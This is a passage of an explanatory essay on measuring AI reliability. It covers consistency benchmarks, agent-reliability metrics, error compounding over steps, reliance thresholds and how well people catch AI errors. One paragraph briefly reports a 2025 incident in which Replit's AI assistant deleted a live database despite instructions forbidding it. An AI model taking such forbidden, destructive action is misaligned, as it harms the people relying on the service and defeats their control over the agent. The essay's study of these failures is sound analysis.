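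The choice of panel may also have affected the rankings. The panel included two models from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If new models share some of their predecessors' weaknesses, the exam will contain more questions that are hard for Google's and Anthropic's models than for OpenAI's, which may partly explain OpenAI's lead. There is no sign that Google designed the exam to favor its own models, the best of which came third.

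In other respects the score may make models look better than they are in practice. The requirement that failures look absurd excludes most mistakes that cost people money. If a model gives the designer the wrong deadline for her tax return, for example, the date will look as sensible as the right one. The exam also leaves out anything that requires expertise, and each question is a single exchange without tools, so it provides no evidence about agents. Excluding tools could also make models look worse, since a model that can run code might crop or enlarge an image before counting what is in it.

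People also get some of these questions wrong. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each seed in the final set correctly, and that the raters' average accuracy on a single attempt was 90.8%. The top five models scored higher than that on single attempts, which is the fair comparison.

### The case for measuring the floor

Kelly and colleagues argue that most benchmarks measure a "ceiling", the hardest thing a model can do, and that developers and users also need to know the "floor", how consistently it does simple things. They say inconsistency leaves people confused about where models are worth using, and that in automated, urgent or critical work, people can use a model only if they are very confident it will finish the task. Few leading benchmarks test whether a model gets the same question right repeatedly, and few test whether it copes with small variations.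 The researchers knew of none that did both across basic text and image tasks.

This is a good argument for having such a test, and the selection of seeds does little to weaken it. Choosing questions that have already caused failures is an efficient way to find out which weaknesses remain, and repeating each question with variations shows whether a failure was a one-off. The test is also good evidence against a strong version of the argument from broad competence, which holds that a model that can solve very hard problems will always get easy ones right. A single family of easy questions that a leading model keeps getting wrong refutes that, however the researchers found it.

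The argument doesn't justify using the score as a standard for trust, such as letting a shop's agent work alone once its model scores 99% on family pass^4. The score depends on how aggressively the exam's writers searched for failures, and they intend to keep searching. Rojas reports that the exam came with a three-week competition offering $50,000 in prizes for everyday questions that current models get wrong, and that winning entries will probably influence later versions. If each new version contains new failures, a model could improve every year while its score stayed the same. The exam may still compare models fairly at a given time.

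"Floor" is also slightly misleading, because it suggests a minimum below which performance doesn't fall. The exam tests only 20 chosen skills, so a model could score 100% and still fail at a simple task that nobody thought to include.

### When the question is wrong

Another way to measure how often models fail easy questions is to use older tests, which weren't designed around the failures of recent models. But these tests contain mistakes. If 3% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect model will score 97%, so a model that scores 97% might be perfect or might be failing questions that matter. Once scores get close to 100%, developers can easily dismiss the remaining failures as noise.

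Vendrow and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* by revising questions from 15 popular benchmarks to leave as few wrong answers and ambiguous questions as possible. They called the results platinum benchmarks. They ran several leading models on each test, inspected by hand every question that any model got wrong, and corrected or removed the faulty ones.

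Only some of the models' apparent mistakes disappeared. Leading models of the time still failed at simple tasks, including arithmetic word problems for primary-school children. Some failures followed patterns. For example, when Vendrow and colleagues asked which of two events in a passage had happened second, some models tended to name the first.

Those models are now nearly two years old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current ones. The study is still useful because it shows that a score just short of perfect can reflect real failures, and that someone has to read the questions to tell those failures from errors in the questions. The method misses a faulty question if every model gives the incorrect answer in the key, as models that had memorized the published answers would.

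Clean questions matter even more for a strict measure like family pass^4. On an ordinary benchmark of 544 questions, one faulty question lowers a model's score by at most 0.2 percentage points. On Humanity's First Exam, it can make the model fail a whole family, which lowers its score by 0.7 points. In the question about steaming mugs, for example, two careful people could disagree about which mugs count as "in the forefront". Agreement among human raters offers some protection, but the best model misses only about ten of the 136 families, so even two or three ambiguous questions would account for a noticeable part of its shortfall.

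### The same questions every day for ten weeks

Both of these tests use questions with fixed answers, but much of what people ask chatbots has answers that change over time. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first report from a project in which the British fact-checking charity put the same questions to leading models every day for ten weeks. For this report, staff manually assessed several chatbots' repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They judged factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, how current the information was, consistency over time and across different wordings, and civic responsibility, which includes balance and not amplifying misinformation.

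On many questions the chatbots were accurate and reliable, and none repeated the central false claims about some of the more sensitive subjects. They were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer. More often, they presented outdated information, such as old policies or figures, as current. Several also gave rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. For example, a person in Edinburgh who asked how much income tax she owed could get the correct answer for someone in London, where the rates are different.

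Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate an error rate, and Full Fact chose subjects that matter to public debate rather than a random sample of what people ask. But the questions are much closer to the designer's than questions about neon signs are, and repeating them for ten weeks is a demanding test. A chatbot with a 99% chance of being right each day would have only about a 49% chance of being right on all 70 days, so a highly accurate chatbot could still give an occasional wrong answer over that period.

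Repeating a question over weeks also picks up changes that repeating it over minutes can't. A developer may update the model, a chatbot that searches the web may find different pages, or the government may change the rule. Measures of consistency can miss errors caused by a rule change. If a chatbot gives the same answer for ten weeks but the law changes after the fifth, it is perfectly consistent but wrong for the last five weeks. Pass^k counts those later answers as wrong only if somebody keeps the answer key up to date.

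## What makes an AI agent reliable besides its average success rate?

Two refund agents can both handle 80% of complaints correctly on average but differ in consistency. The steady agent always succeeds on the same 80% of complaints and always fails on the rest, while the erratic agent has an 80% chance of success on each attempt at any complaint.

Two agents with the same average success rate can differ in outcome consistency, which measures how similar an agent's results are when it repeats a task. A tester runs each task several times and records p, the share of runs that succeed. The task scores (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if exactly half succeed. The agent's outcome consistency is the average score over all tasks.

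| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1.0 | 0.36 |
| pass^5 (all five attempts succeed) | 80% | 33% |

The steady agent is easier to deploy safely, provided its failures share a recognisable feature. If it always mishandles complaints about orders that arrived in two parcels, the shop can send those to a person and leave the rest to the agent. No such rule would help with the erratic agent, because a complaint it handled correctly in testing still has a one in five chance of going wrong the next day. The shop has to check everything it does or accept the errors.

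The erratic agent's one advantage is that repetition makes it more accurate. If, before paying a refund, the shop asks it five times whether one is due and follows the majority answer, the decision will be right 94% of the time. Asking the steady agent five times does not change its decision.

### Four dimensions of reliability

Outcome consistency is one of twelve measures that Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose for agents. The researchers, who work at Princeton University, looked at how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries judge their equipment. They found four recurring concerns:

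- **Consistency:** does the system behave the same way when conditions are the same?
- **Robustness:** does it keep working when conditions change?
- **Predictability:** can it recognise when it is likely to fail?
- **Safety:** how much harm do its failures do?

To measure an agent's consistency, Rabanser and colleagues compare its outcomes across runs, as well as which actions it takes, in what order, and how much each run costs. An agent that costs fifty times as much on one run as on the next is hard to budget for, even if it is right both times. The researchers accept that variety can be useful, for example in brainstorming, and suggest that users drop the measures that don't suit their purpose.

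Each robustness score is the agent's accuracy under altered conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. The researchers made tools fail at random, changed the format of data (a departure time of 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM) and reworded requests the way people really type, with abbreviations, typos and half-finished sentences.

To measure predictability, they asked the agent after each task to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Calibration compares those ratings with how often the agent was right. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks to which it gives 80% confidence. Discrimination is how well the ratings separate successes from failures, measured by AUROC, on which 0.5 is no better than chance. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every task is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings give no clue about which results to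 check. A third measure, based on the Brier score, combines the two:

predictability = 1 − average of (c − y)²

Here c is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed. The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA is a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In the airline part of τ-bench, the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or issues refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26. The protocol called for five runs of each task.

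### What improved and what didn't

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of rapid progress in accuracy, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. They published the scores online in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The table compares newer models with older ones from the same developer, using the leaderboard's *Provider* listing for Google and the entries *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

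| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Robustness to rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GAIA | 46.7% | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, GAIA | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, τ-bench | 59.0% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, τ-bench | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
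| GPT-5.2, τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

Calibration improved in all three pairs. Discrimination improved clearly for OpenAI's model. For Google's, it stayed close to chance on τ-bench and got much worse on GAIA. A shop that used Gemini 3.5 Flash and had staff check the cases with the lowest confidence would do little better than by checking cases at random.

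The models' calibration may have improved because they became more accurate, not because they became better at judging their own work. Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence on every task. If its accuracy rises from 20% to 80%, its calibration score rises from 0.3 to 0.9 and its predictability score from 0.35 to 0.83, even though its confidence ratings still don't distinguish the tasks it gets right from those it gets wrong. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained models to be less overconfident. That is possible, but higher accuracy with unchanged confidence would produce much the same pattern.

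Rewording still causes failures. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.88 on GAIA, meaning its accuracy fell from 79% to about 70% when the same questions were put in casual language. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Benchmark* listing for GAIA shows scores from 0.66 to 1.00 across all 15 agents. GPT-4o wrote the rewordings, which weren't always equivalent to the originals. For example, a question about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands became an easier question about the population of Paris. Other rewordings may have been harder than the originals. But real customers write unclear messages too, so a shop has reason to worry about the drop whatever its cause.

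Most agents coped well with failing tools and changed formats, and Rabanser and colleagues find it odd that agents can handle technical faults yet struggle with changes in phrasing. This may be partly because the fault test was mild. It interrupted 20% of tool calls, but the code outlined in the paper retries each interrupted call up to three times, with successive recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%, so only about 2% of calls would fail.

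The consistency results rest on few observations. The τ-bench accuracy figures are all multiples of 1/78, which suggests that the 26 tasks were each run three times rather than the planned five. If so, GPT-5.5 succeeded in some runs and failed in others on five tasks, GPT-5.2 did so on six, and their difference in outcome consistency comes from a single task. Using few runs also makes agents look more consistent than they are, because an erratic agent will sometimes succeed three times in a row by luck. The erratic refund agent, whose true score is 0.36, would score 0.57 on average with three runs and 0.49 with five.

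An agent can be consistently wrong. In the entry *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a model from March 2024 has an outcome consistency of 0.76, not far below GPT-5.5's, but an accuracy of 20.5%. The overall reliability score can also be high for an inaccurate agent. On GAIA, one agent that gets only 25.7% of answers right has a reliability of 0.82, while Holistic Agent Leaderboard figures give GPT-5.5 a reliability of 0.79 and an accuracy of 62.8%. The higher reliability score is not a reason to choose the less accurate agent, so the score is useful only alongside accuracy.

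### Why safety stays out of the average

For safety, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o read the record of each run and decide whether the agent had broken a rule, for example by refunding the wrong amount or failing to check a customer's identity. Violations count as 0.25, 0.5 or 1 depending on their severity, and the score is

safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of violations)

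Rabanser and colleagues report the safety score separately because averaging it with the other scores would hide rare disasters. An agent that scores 0.80 on each of the other three dimensions and does the worst kind of harm on one task in 100 has a safety score of 0.99, so including safety would raise its overall score from 0.80 to about 0.85. The researchers treat safety as a hard constraint, so that good scores on the other dimensions can't make up for a decline in safety.

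An agent can score high on safety and still break rules fairly often. GPT-5.5's safety score on τ-bench is 0.96, but it broke a rule in 6.4% of runs, or about one conversation in 16. Recent models generally break fewer rules than older ones. For all of them, the most common violation was a financial error, such as a wrong charge or refund, which the online shop needs its agent to avoid.

In a well-known severe failure in 2025, an AI assistant made by Replit, a software development tools company, deleted a database that a live service was using, despite instructions forbidding it. Rabanser and colleagues argue that tests of failure severity and of responses to reworded instructions could have revealed the weakness before release. They made this argument in hindsight, without testing Replit's assistant. If the assistant would delete a database once in 10,000 sessions, 130 test runs would have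 had about a 1% chance of catching the problem. Denying it permission to delete the database would have prevented the loss, but wouldn't have made the assistant more reliable.

### Would a capable enough model be reliable anyway?

These qualities need separate measurement as long as agents make mistakes, because two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways, as the steady and erratic refund agents do. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a model that is always right would also be consistent, robust and safe from its own mistakes, but they point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

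More accurate agents also tend to be more reliable. Across the 15 agents on the tracker, accuracy and overall reliability correlate at about 0.92. Part of this correlation arises because the predictability score rises with accuracy even if an agent's confidence ratings stay useless. But high accuracy also mathematically limits how inconsistent an agent can be. An agent that is right 80% of the time can have an outcome consistency score as low as 0.36, while one that is right 99% of the time can't score below 0.96.

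Whether the improvements are "small" also depends on how the score is built. It averages robustness, consistency and predictability. Between the lowest-ranked agent and the highest, consistency rises from 0.72 to 0.82 and predictability from 0.43 to 0.84, but robustness rises only from 0.92 to 0.94. Robustness was already near its maximum, so a third of the average could hardly rise however much the models improved.

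In *New Paper*, an essay about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say that when an agent acts alone and the stakes are high, being right 99% of the time isn't good enough if nobody can predict the remaining 1%. They think accuracy in such cases would have to reach between 99.9% and 99.999% before the nature of the failures stopped mattering, and they don't think agents built on language models are on track for that.

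They offer no calculation for those figures, and the right figure must depend on the job. But they are right that higher accuracy makes failures rarer without limiting how bad each one is or helping anyone predict the next one.

It is less certain how far the results apply to other agents, because two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do and Rabanser and colleagues used only one scaffold for each. A scaffold is the software that gives a model tools and carries out its actions, and it can change the results greatly. When the team audited their GAIA scaffold, they found that agents could access the answers in a folder or on public websites, and that missing code made every task with an Excel file fail. They fixed these problems, but the Excel bug shows that an agent can fail consistently for reasons unrelated to the model.

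The team also set randomness to zero for most models, which probably made them look more consistent than they would be in normal use. Reasoning models don't offer that setting. The newest models in the study date from April and May 2026, so they are older than the leaders on Humanity's First Exam.

### How errors add up over many steps

Unlike a chatbot answering one question, an agent may have to get many steps right to complete one task. To issue a refund, for example, it may have to read the complaint, find the order, check the policy, work out the amount, make the payment and write to the customer. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and one mistake ruins the task, then the agent completes an n-step task with probability pⁿ. This is the formula for pass^k, applied to the steps of one task instead of repeated attempts at it.

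| Success per step | 6 steps | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 35% | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 94% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.0% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.0% |

An agent that gets 99% of steps right fails about one refund in 17 and finishes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. To finish 99% of 100-step tasks, it would have to get 99.99% of steps right.

Both of the formula's assumptions can fail. An agent may notice and correct a mistake, and engineers can add checks between steps, such as ordinary software that confirms a refund doesn't exceed the price paid. If such checks catch nine errors in ten and the agent repeats the step each time, success over 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. Errors also tend to cluster in the harder tasks, so more of the other tasks finish without an error than the formula predicts.

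Long tasks can make each step harder. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, describes a study of web-browsing agents. Their success rates of 40 to 50% on short versions of a task could fall below 10% when the same task was part of a longer history of interactions, even though the model still had all the information it needed. The agents mostly lost track of the original goal or got stuck repeating themselves. In another study cited in the review, software agents in long conversations reread files they had already processed and repeated tool calls that had already failed.

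### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that agents can complete. It times human experts on software and research tasks and gives the same tasks to models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long the tasks it completes half the time take human experts. Its 80% time horizon, which is always shorter, is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

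According to Albayaydh and colleagues, METR found in 2025 that leading models succeeded almost every time on tasks that took people less than about four minutes, but less than 10% of the time on those that took more than about four hours. The length of task that models could complete half the time had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. If that pace held, this length grew about eightfold from March 2025 to December 2026.

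The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that a simple model could explain how success falls with length. The agent has the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of the task, which statisticians call a constant hazard. Success then halves each time the task gets longer by one 50% horizon:

probability of success = 0.5^(t/H)

Here t is the length of the task and H is the 50% horizon. With a horizon of one hour, the formula gives 95% success at four minutes and 6% at four hours, which is close to METR's findings. Solving it for other success rates shows how short the tasks must be for an agent to be dependable. For an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours, the results are:

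| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Longest task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 8 hours |
| 80% | about 1/3 | 2 hours 35 minutes |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 73 minutes |
| 99% | about 1/69 | 7 minutes |
| 99.9% | about 1/693 | 42 seconds |

On this model, an agent that can do eight-hour tasks half the time is 99% reliable only on seven-minute tasks. Someone told that it "can do eight-hour tasks" could easily expect much more of it.

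The bottom rows are much less certain than the top ones, because they assume the same curve holds far from the point that METR estimates best. Agents will be more reliable on short tasks than the table suggests if they mostly fail late, after losing track of a long task, and less reliable if they often fail at the start, by misreading the request. An agent might even fall short of 99% on the shortest tasks, and so have no 99% horizon. The best model on Humanity's First Exam got 97.8% of single attempts right on questions that take people moments, although the exam's writers had looked for questions that models fail.

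### The cost of each further nine

Engineers often count reliability in nines, so a demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine, while 99% is two and 99.9% is three. In a guest post for VentureBeat, the engineer Nikhil Mungel quotes Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that "every single nine is the same amount of work".

Mungel gives no data for this rule of thumb, but Rabanser and colleagues expect the same pattern. If their reliability scores kept rising at the same rate, agents would reach 100% in about three years. They consider this implausible because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

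Time horizons allow a rough estimate of how fast reliability will improve. If an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, cutting its failure rate on short tasks to a tenth requires a 50% horizon (the length of task it completes half the time) ten times as long. If the horizon doubles every seven months, each tenfold cut takes about 23 months. An agent that now succeeds on 99% of five-minute jobs would reach 99.9% in about two years and 99.99% in about four. The pace could change if developers put in more people and computing power each year.

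Each additional nine takes the same work, however, but brings a smaller benefit. The refund agent in the invented example makes 200 mistakes a month, at an average cost of $50. Another nine would save the shop $9,000 a month, the one after that $900 and the next $90. If mistakes never cost much more than $50, the shop would soon have no reason to pay for further nines, but it would have a much stronger reason if one of the remaining failures could empty its bank account.

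## How accurate must a system be before relying on it makes sense?

The value of another nine depends on what a right answer gains and what a wrong one costs. Suppose that acting on a right answer gains G, acting on a wrong one loses L, and not relying on the system gives zero. If the answer is right with probability q, relying on it is worth, on average,

q × G − (1 − q) × L

This is more than zero only if

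q > L / (G + L)

The right-hand side is the reliance threshold. Relying on the system is better than not relying on it when its probability of being right is above this threshold. The threshold depends only on the ratio of loss to gain. If a wrong answer loses nine times as much as a right one gains, the threshold is 90%.

### Emails, taxes and refunds

The losses in this table are the average severities from the first invented example, and the gains are also invented. A usable email draft saves the office worker $3 of his time, a correct answer saves the designer the $100 in extra tax she would have paid without the deduction, and a correct refund saves the shop $4 of a clerk's time.

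| Job | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Reliance threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending an email draft unread | $3 | $2 | 40% |
| Acting on a tax answer | $100 | $300 | 75% |
| Paying a refund unchecked | $4 | $50 | 93% |

The refund agent has the highest threshold because each correct refund gains so little, even though a wrong refund costs only a sixth as much as a wrong tax answer. Routine, low-value work can therefore require more accuracy than work that sounds more serious.

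A system that is right 99% of the time exceeds all three thresholds. This supports people who favour wide use on present evidence, since for many everyday jobs, waiting for near-perfection would do more harm than the errors. But q is the probability of being right on the specific question asked, and it could be below 75% for a designer who also sleeps in her studio, even if the model's average is 99%.

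The average dollar loss can also understate how bad errors are. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, points out that a person of moderate means might sensibly bet $1 on terms that would be foolish for $1,000. If a single wrong refund could ruin the shop, the owner should count it as worse than its dollar value. If that makes the average error as bad for her as losing $1,000, the threshold rises to 99.6% and the 99% agent no longer meets it.

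She could also reduce the loss from each error by having ordinary software block any refund above $20. If a wrong refund then costs at most $20, the threshold falls to 83% or less, even if the agent doesn't improve. Some losses can't be limited this way. Jeffrey remarks that someone who tries the ice on a lake can't arrange to fall in only part way.

### What the user would do otherwise

Not relying on the system rarely gives exactly zero, because people do something else instead. Suppose the alternative is right with probability a and costs k to use, and its right and wrong answers have the same consequences as the system's. The threshold becomes

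a − k / (G + L)

If the designer would otherwise guess and be right 60% of the time, the model only has to be right more than 60% of the time. If she could ask a friend who answers such questions for free and is right 98% of the time, the model has to be right more than 98% of the time. If she would instead pay $20 to an equally accurate accountant, the threshold falls to 93%, because she would accept a few more errors to save the fee. The model, the question and the consequences of an error are the same in all three cases.

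No single accuracy figure can therefore show that a general-purpose system is good enough. A 95% requirement would stop the office worker from using drafts that save him time, but would let the designer replace her friend with something worse. The developer who might set such a figure does not know what each user stands to lose or who else they could ask.

### Should the evidence depend on the stakes?

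Philosophers of science have long argued about whether higher stakes demand stronger evidence. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, reasons that no evidence ever completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. People testing whether a drug contains a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient should demand more confidence than people testing a batch of belt buckles for defects. Rudner concludes that scientists have to make ethical judgments to do science at all. The philosopher Carl Hempel later introduced the term "inductive risk" for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

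Jeffrey replies that assessing evidence should be kept separate from deciding how to act on it. He imagines a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of active virus. The probability might be high enough for a vet to inoculate pet monkeys but not for a doctor to inoculate children. A scientist who simply accepts or rejects the hypothesis that the batch is virus-free would misguide one of them, and applying the strictest standard to everyone would needlessly deny the monkeys the vaccine. The scientist should instead tell both the probability and let each decide.

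Rudner had anticipated this reply. He says that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value, which again requires deciding that the evidence is strong enough. Jeffrey answers that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he concedes that his view has great difficulties. Physics textbooks, for example, present Maxwell's equations as laws and attach no probability to them.

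Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, makes two further objections to leaving value judgments to the people who apply the science. First, people treat what scientists affirm as authoritative and act on it, so scientists share responsibility for the foreseeable results of being wrong. Second, scientists risk error long before they announce a conclusion, as they choose methods, classify data and interpret results. In studies of whether dioxins cause cancer in laboratory animals, a stricter standard of statistical significance produces fewer false alarms but misses more real harm. Scientists choose that standard, and a regulator who sees only their conclusion can't undo the choice.

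Jeffrey's vaccine example fits general-purpose AI systems closely, since they have far more kinds of user than a vet and a doctor. Someone who certifies a model as "accurate enough" makes one decision for all of them, whereas published failure rates for well-defined uses would let the designer and the shop apply their own thresholds. But Douglas is right that the failure rates would already contain value judgments. The safety score in the Princeton study of agents weights the worst rule violations four times as heavily as the mildest. A shop might accept that ratio for wrong refunds, but a hospital probably wouldn't accept it for wrong doses. Testers can't avoid such choices, but they can publish the unweighted number of errors of each kind, which leaves more of the judgment to the people who will bear the losses.

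Stakes also affect how much evidence is worth collecting. For a single tax question, an uncertain estimate of 90% accuracy leads to the same choice as a well-supported one. A shop that will pay thousands of refunds can test the agent first, and the more a wrong decision would cost, the more testing is worth paying for. Sullivan (2022), in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, similarly argues that inductive risk raises the standard for validating a machine-learning model against the outside world.

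### Do people catch AI errors?

A system that falls short of the threshold may still be usable if someone checks its work. If its error rate is p and reviewers catch and correct a share d of the errors, the rate that remains is

p × (1 − d)

The first invented example assumed that office workers catch nine out of ten errors, which reduces a 1% error rate to 0.1%. Many organisations depend on such checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study of 86 deployed systems in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation.

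*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States. Seventy per cent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and about three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they checked its output at least some of the time. But people may check less than they say, and checking doesn't always find the error.

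Experiments that plant errors measure d more directly. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers deliberately made some of an AI system's ratings of teaching videos wrong, then had experts review the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors. They caught 29% of those off by two points and 55% of those off by four, so they missed almost half of even the larger errors.

They also objected to 10% of the correct ratings, a cost that p(1 − d) leaves out. If a system is wrong once in 100 times and its reviewers perform like these experts, about 96% of the outputs they object to will be correct. Investigating those takes time, and reviewers who overrule the system may replace right answers with wrong ones. If they spoil a share f of the right answers, the final error rate is

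p × (1 − d) + (1 − p) × f

With p at 1%, reviewers who changed even 1% of the right answers to wrong ones would cancel out the benefit of catching every error. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people used a model that was right 90% of the time to help them judge whether statements were truthful. Their final judgments were right only 76% of the time, so they would have done better by always agreeing with the model. People are notoriously bad at detecting lies, though, and reviewers who know the subject should do less damage.

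Training may not be enough to prevent over-reliance. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial that ran in Pakistan in mid-2025. According to NEJM Clinician, its 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions, which were error-free for one group but included deliberate, clinically significant errors for the other. About 70% consulted them, and the physicians given flawed advice scored significantly lower. The errors mattered, but some of the gap may have come from good advice helping the other group. The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so it can't show how much worse the flawed advice was than no advice.

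A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy on 72 physicians. Half of the recommendations they saw contained serious errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic light for each case, based on accuracy ratings from three other language models. That group scored significantly higher. Unlike a general warning, the traffic light showed physicians which cases most needed attention. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared several prompts to think harder about AI-written plans, and found that the share of errors people missed differed significantly between them.

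### Vigilance when errors are rare

In the follow-up trial, half the advice was wrong. The shop's clerk would see one wrong refund in 100, and for several reasons she would probably catch a smaller share of them.

Researchers who study automation have observed this for decades. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected more of an automated system's failures when it was less reliable, though still fewer than people doing the task by hand. AI users interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) similarly said they checked less when the stakes seemed low or they were short of time. One participant checked the system's work at first but then stopped: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

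Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, who also led the experiment with consultants, tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. He hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés each, randomly assigned them AI recommendations of different quality, or none, and told them which kind they were getting. Harvard D3 reports that the three AI systems were roughly 99%, 85% and 75% accurate. Recruiters with higher-quality AI spent less time and effort on the résumés and judged the applicants less accurately than those with lower-quality AI.

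Dell'Acqua's explanation holds even for people who are neither lazy nor foolish. In his model, a recruiter can either follow the AI or make an extra effort that always leads to the right decision. Suppose she finds the effort worthwhile only if it raises her chance of being right by more than 10 percentage points. If the AI's recommendation has an 85% chance of being right, she makes the effort and decides correctly. If it has a 95% chance, she follows the AI and is wrong 5% of the time. She is better off with the more accurate AI because it saves her the effort, but her employer ends up with more errors. Her decisions become more accurate again as the AI approaches perfection.

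Dell'Acqua concludes that firms may sometimes do better with a worse AI. That can make sense if people know things the AI doesn't, but it is a strange way to keep them attentive. A firm could instead keep the better AI and change how people check it, for example by changing how they are paid. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove that if a firm pays reviewers only according to the accuracy of the final work, the pay needed to keep them checking grows without limit as the AI's errors become rarer. If pay rises in proportion to accuracy, it has to grow at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate.

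Suppose a careful check takes effort that the shop's clerk values at $1 and catches 90% of errors, and the shop pays her a bonus for each refund that turns out right. If the agent is wrong 1% of the time, checking raises her chance of the bonus by 0.9 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $111 per refund to make checking worthwhile for her. At an error rate of 0.1%, the bonus must be over $1,100.

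As a solution, Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying reviewers for catching them. If the shop secretly makes 5% of the agent's refunds wrong and pays the clerk $23 for each one she corrects, a careful check earns her slightly over $1 on average, however good the agent is. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and the shop must make sure it never pays them out.

Planting errors may also counteract the prevalence effect, which is people's tendency to miss more of what they are searching for when it is rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of those images on average. Taking a majority vote of seven people made this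 worse, because voting amplifies the more common answer, and people missed the cancerous cells more often than they found them.

Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, where 20% of the images showed cancerous cells. Workers also saw practice images with known answers. When half of the practice images were cancerous, instead of 20%, workers missed fewer cancerous cells in the real images. Asking workers for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses. These experiments concern cells, not AI errors, and the same percentages may not apply to refunds. But a leading model's errors on routine work may be much rarer than one in ten, so if people also miss more AI errors when those errors are rare, the effect could be large.

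Some loss of vigilance is sensible, because checking costs time. It is worthwhile only if

p × d × L > cost of the check

If the agent is wrong 1% of the time and an error on a refund would cost the shop $50, a check that catches 90% of errors saves an average of 45 cents per refund, so it isn't worth doing if it costs a dollar. If an error would cost $500, the check saves $4.50 and is worth doing at that price. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested whether an AI reviewer follows this logic. A full check of a draft took 27 minutes and a missed error wasted ten hours, so a full check saved time on average only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. When told the true error rate, the AI reviewer nearly always checked either everything or nothing, and it switched between the two at around 4.5%. A perfectly rational reviewer would therefore stop checking once errors became rare enough,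 which is a mistake if the remaining errors do more damage than the reviewer believes.

### How requirements rise with autonomy

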